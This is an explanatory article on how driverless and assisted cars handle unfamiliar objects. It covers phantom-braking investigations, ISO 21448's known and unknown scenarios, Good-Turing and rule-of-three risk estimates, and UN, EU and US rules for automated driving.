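The largest public record of needless braking concerns driver assistance rather than driverless cars. In February 2022, the American regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into "phantom braking" in about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. Drivers reported that the cars slowed suddenly when nothing was in the way. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the agency and Tesla together received about 25,900 reports, excluding duplicates.

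The cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speeds, often on sunny days with shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA identified no collisions. By the gap formula, if a car slows by 20 mph and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to respond, the gap shrinks by about 13 metres. Most drivers at highway speeds would have had that much room.

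NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla, citing the low demonstrated hazard. Tesla had changed its software in early 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The agency added that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect. Some of the data also fitted Tesla's move from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. That is consistent with a second sensor being useful, but it does not prove that removing radar caused the braking.

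These drivers could correct the error, but a driverless car has nobody to press the accelerator. Sudden braking by automated vehicles has also led to collisions. In 2024 the agency began investigating Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, after two of its test vehicles braked unexpectedly and motorcyclists ran into them from behind. Zoox recalled the software, and the agency closed the investigation in 2025.

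The Tesla figures count only the events that people reported and do not include the distance driven, so they are not a false alarm rate. To set C_brake, a company would need records of how often its cars slowed needlessly, how sharply, and how close the vehicle behind came.

### What "unknown" means in ISO 21448

Even with a well-chosen threshold, the system will miss some hazards. The main international standard on this remaining risk is ISO 21448, "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, such as a detector that was never trained to recognise kangaroos. An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a broken sensor.

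*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains that the standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Its goal is to make the unknown and hazardous group as small as possible. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the number of scenarios in a group does not indicate how much risk it carries. For example, a thousand hazards that each occur once in a billion kilometres together occur once per million kilometres, while a single familiar hazard, such as a deer at dusk, might occur far more often.

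Developers must evaluate the risk from known scenarios directly and show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. If some risk remains, they set acceptance criteria for it, then monitor the vehicles after release to check whether their estimate was accurate, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). The standard does not supply the figures, but *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* notes that it suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk. The standard also does not define "hazardous behaviour", a term it uses often, according to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023).

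*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) explains that "known" in this standard describes what engineers know beforehand about the scenarios a vehicle may meet. The word does not describe what the detector has learned. The table shows how the two meanings combine.

| | Engineers have identified the scenario | Nobody has identified the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Known class | A pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk | A pedestrian pushes a bicycle across the road where the designers expected no one to cross |
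| Known unknown | A dog runs into the road, and the developers chose not to label dogs | A wheeled bin, unlabelled in many training images, blows into the lane |
| Unknown unknown | A kangaroo appears, and the hazard list includes kangaroos but the training images do not | A mirror ball rolls down the road |

An engineer can move the kangaroo into the left-hand column by adding one line to a document, but that won't help the detector find it. Training the detector on labelled pictures of kangaroos would make them a known class, but it would not reveal that a camera system that uses the ground to estimate distance gets the distance wrong when a kangaroo is in mid-hop.

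Some authors merge the two meanings. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives samples from outside the training distribution as an example of "unsafe-unknown" situations, which would make the kangaroo an unknown scenario even if it were on the engineers' list. The difference affects testing because, if kangaroos are on the list, developers can put a dummy kangaroo on a test track and see whether the car stops. Waiting for enough kangaroos to appear in ordinary driving would be slower and more dangerous.

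### Estimating how often something new will appear

Nobody can list the objects that a fleet has not yet met, but it is possible to estimate how often it will meet one. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed the method from their wartime codebreaking. It uses the number of types that have appeared exactly once:

chance that the next encounter is of a new type ≈ types met exactly once / all encounters

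Suppose a fleet has recorded 100,000 encounters with objects on or near the road, and 40 types of object appeared exactly once. The estimated chance that the next encounter involves a new type is 40/100,000, or 0.04%, about one in every 2,500 encounters.

This works because the next encounter should resemble one picked at random from the record. If we remove one of the 100,000 encounters at random, the other 99,999 will include the same type of object unless we removed one of the 40 objects seen only once. The chance of that is 0.04%, so the chance that the next encounter involves a new type of object should be about the same.

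The estimate has a margin of error, which depends on how many types appeared once and how many appeared twice:

standard error ≈ √(types met once + 2 × types met twice) / all encounters

If 30 types appeared exactly twice, the standard error is √100 / 100,000, or 0.01%, so the true chance is probably between 0.02% and 0.06%.

Several things can make the estimate wrong:

- The fleet must record the objects. A detector that treats every new object as background would report no new types, and the estimate would be zero. People or a separate obstacle sensor need to check a sample of the drives.
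- Encounters must be independent. If 12 cars pass the same fallen ladder in an hour, the ladder no longer counts as a type that appeared once. Developers should count it as one encounter.
- People must divide objects into types consistently. Counting each breed of dog separately would produce more types that appear only once, and a higher estimate.
- Future roads must resemble past ones. The method cannot predict what a new city will add.

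The last condition fails as soon as a company expands. Suppose it moves from Phoenix to Canberra, where 0.5% of encounters involve kangaroos, wombats and other types that its cars never encountered in Phoenix. The chance of a new type is then about 0.54%, more than 13 times the Phoenix estimate, and the Phoenix data could not have revealed this. The company should start a new count in Canberra with a safety driver in each car. If the first 1,000 encounters include six types that are new to the fleet and appear only once each, the local estimate is 0.6%.

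A change of season or operating hours can have a similar effect in the same city. A fleet that has driven only by day has little data on the animals that come out at night.

The risk from new types of object depends on how often the car meets one, how often it fails to respond, and how often that failure causes a collision. Suppose the 100,000 encounters took place over 10 million km, and the fleet met a new type every 250,000 km. If the car fails to respond to 10% of new types, and 5% of those failures lead to a collision, the result is one collision every 50 million km. The failure rate is the least reliable of these figures, because developers have to estimate it from tests with objects they already have.

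### How far a clean record can go

Developers can also estimate risk from the distance a fleet has driven without a given kind of event. If the event happens at a constant rate λ per kilometre, the chance of seeing none in n kilometres is e^(−λn). This falls to 5% when λn is about 3. So if no event has occurred in n kilometres, developers can be 95% confident that

λ < 3 / n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, if a fleet drives n km without a collision, the 95% upper limit on its collision rate is about 3/n per km. After 30 million km without hitting an animal, we can therefore be 95% confident that the fleet would hit fewer than one every 10 million km, but not that the rate is zero. Confirming the earlier estimate of one collision in 50 million km would take 150 million km without such a collision. A single collision over that distance would raise the upper limit to about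 4.7/n.

Deaths are rarer still. The European Commission's regulation gives an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one in 10 million hours, although manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. Showing by the rule of three that a vehicle meets this limit takes 30 million hours without a death, or 1.5 billion km at an average of 50 km/h. Waymo's cars have driven 200 million miles, which at that speed would take about 6.4 million hours, roughly a fifth of the time needed. If a company allowed unfamiliar objects to cause only a tenth of the permitted deaths, it would need ten times the distance to show that they did not exceed their share.

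The rule assumes a constant rate, so strictly, each major software update restarts the count. A company that drives 20 million km a month and changes its detector every month has only 20 million km of evidence about the current version. The company may reasonably argue that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, but it needs other tests to support that.

Moving to a new place breaks the assumption more seriously. Thirty million kilometres in central Phoenix provide almost no evidence about the risk of hitting deer on a forest road, because the fleet may have met very few large animals in the city. Developers can reduce this problem by counting encounters instead of kilometres, which gives a more relevant figure. If the cars have met 300 large animals without a collision, the same rule gives an upper limit of about 1 collision per 100 encounters.

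### What the rules require

Since no company can drive far enough to test every case, the main standards and rules call for a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for its intended use. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard that Koopman helped to write, is built around one. It has long lists of hazards and design weaknesses that developers must consider. They should also collect surprises from real driving and revise the argument when one shows it to be wrong. The standard sets no pass mark and does not list the objects that a car must recognise.

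#### United Nations

The UN's new framework takes a similar approach. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that its two parts are numbered UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Sidley quotes the draft technical regulation as requiring that a system "shall detect and respond to objects and events relevant" to its driving. If the system cannot avoid a collision, it must try to reduce the severity. The text contains no numerical performance limits. It requires manufacturers to present a safety case and to investigate and report safety problems after release. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* gives the general standard of safety as that of a "competent and careful human driver".

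These requirements apply whether or not the detector has a name for the object, so an unlabelled dog is relevant if it affects the driving. How far they protect animals is still under discussion. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* reproduces the record of a May 2026 meeting at which the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road users". Experts at the meeting noted that the draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some asked whether the change would require cars to respond to insects, and the group agreed to discuss it further in July.

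According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, another proposal would add animals and children, including those "in or adjacent to the roadway, under the vehicle carriage", to the examples of safety-relevant objects in the guidance that accompanies the rules. The wording would cover a case like that of Kit Kat, the cat under the stopped Waymo.

The UN's rule for driver assistance is much less demanding. According to its text on EUR-Lex, such systems "are not designed to handle each and every situation", and the driver is expected to remain in control.

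#### European Union

The European Commission's regulation is more specific. It requires vehicles to respond to obstacles such as debris and lost cargo, and to be able to detect the risk of hitting "a suddenly appearing obstacle". To help manufacturers devise tests, it also lists objects and events, including animals standing in the lane, entering or leaving it, or on the shoulder, and loose objects such as shopping carts. A European manufacturer that never considered animals would find it hard to argue that it had followed the regulation.

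The duty to handle emergencies covers "reasonably foreseeable" scenarios. A moose in Sweden clearly qualifies, but a mirror ball may not. However, the requirement to detect suddenly appearing obstacles applies to objects because they are in the road, so it covers a mirror ball even if the manufacturer did not foresee one. The regulation's detailed figures for emergency manoeuvres concern vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. For example, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h, but the regulation sets no equivalent figure for a deer.

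The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment made in March 2026, added rules for cars that park themselves. It lets manufacturers specify the "smallest relevant object", the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Testers then place such an object around the car and in its path. A test with a child-sized dummy would show little about whether the car could detect a cat. The car must also avoid every collision with road users or obstacles in its path, at a maximum speed of 30 km/h. The amendment lifted the limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type, but only for automated parking.

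#### United States

The United States had no comparable federal regulation when Sidley reviewed the law in March 2026, and American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) requested public comment on whether the draft was feasible and compatible with American standards. The UN text does not become American law automatically. After the UN adopts such a regulation, each country that signed the underlying agreement is expected to begin its own process for adopting some or all of it, or to explain why it cannot. Sidley thought the United States would almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules.

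American regulators therefore rely heavily on what happens after vehicles are on the road. They can investigate defects, as they did with Tesla and Zoox, and companies recall faulty software. NHTSA has also asked for approval to extend its crash reporting requirements for three years, with changes meant to reduce the burden on companies and focus on safety-critical information. Crash reports can reveal an object that a detector failed to recognise, but only after a vehicle has hit it. They would be more useful for finding unfamiliar objects if companies also had to report near misses and how the detector had classified the object.
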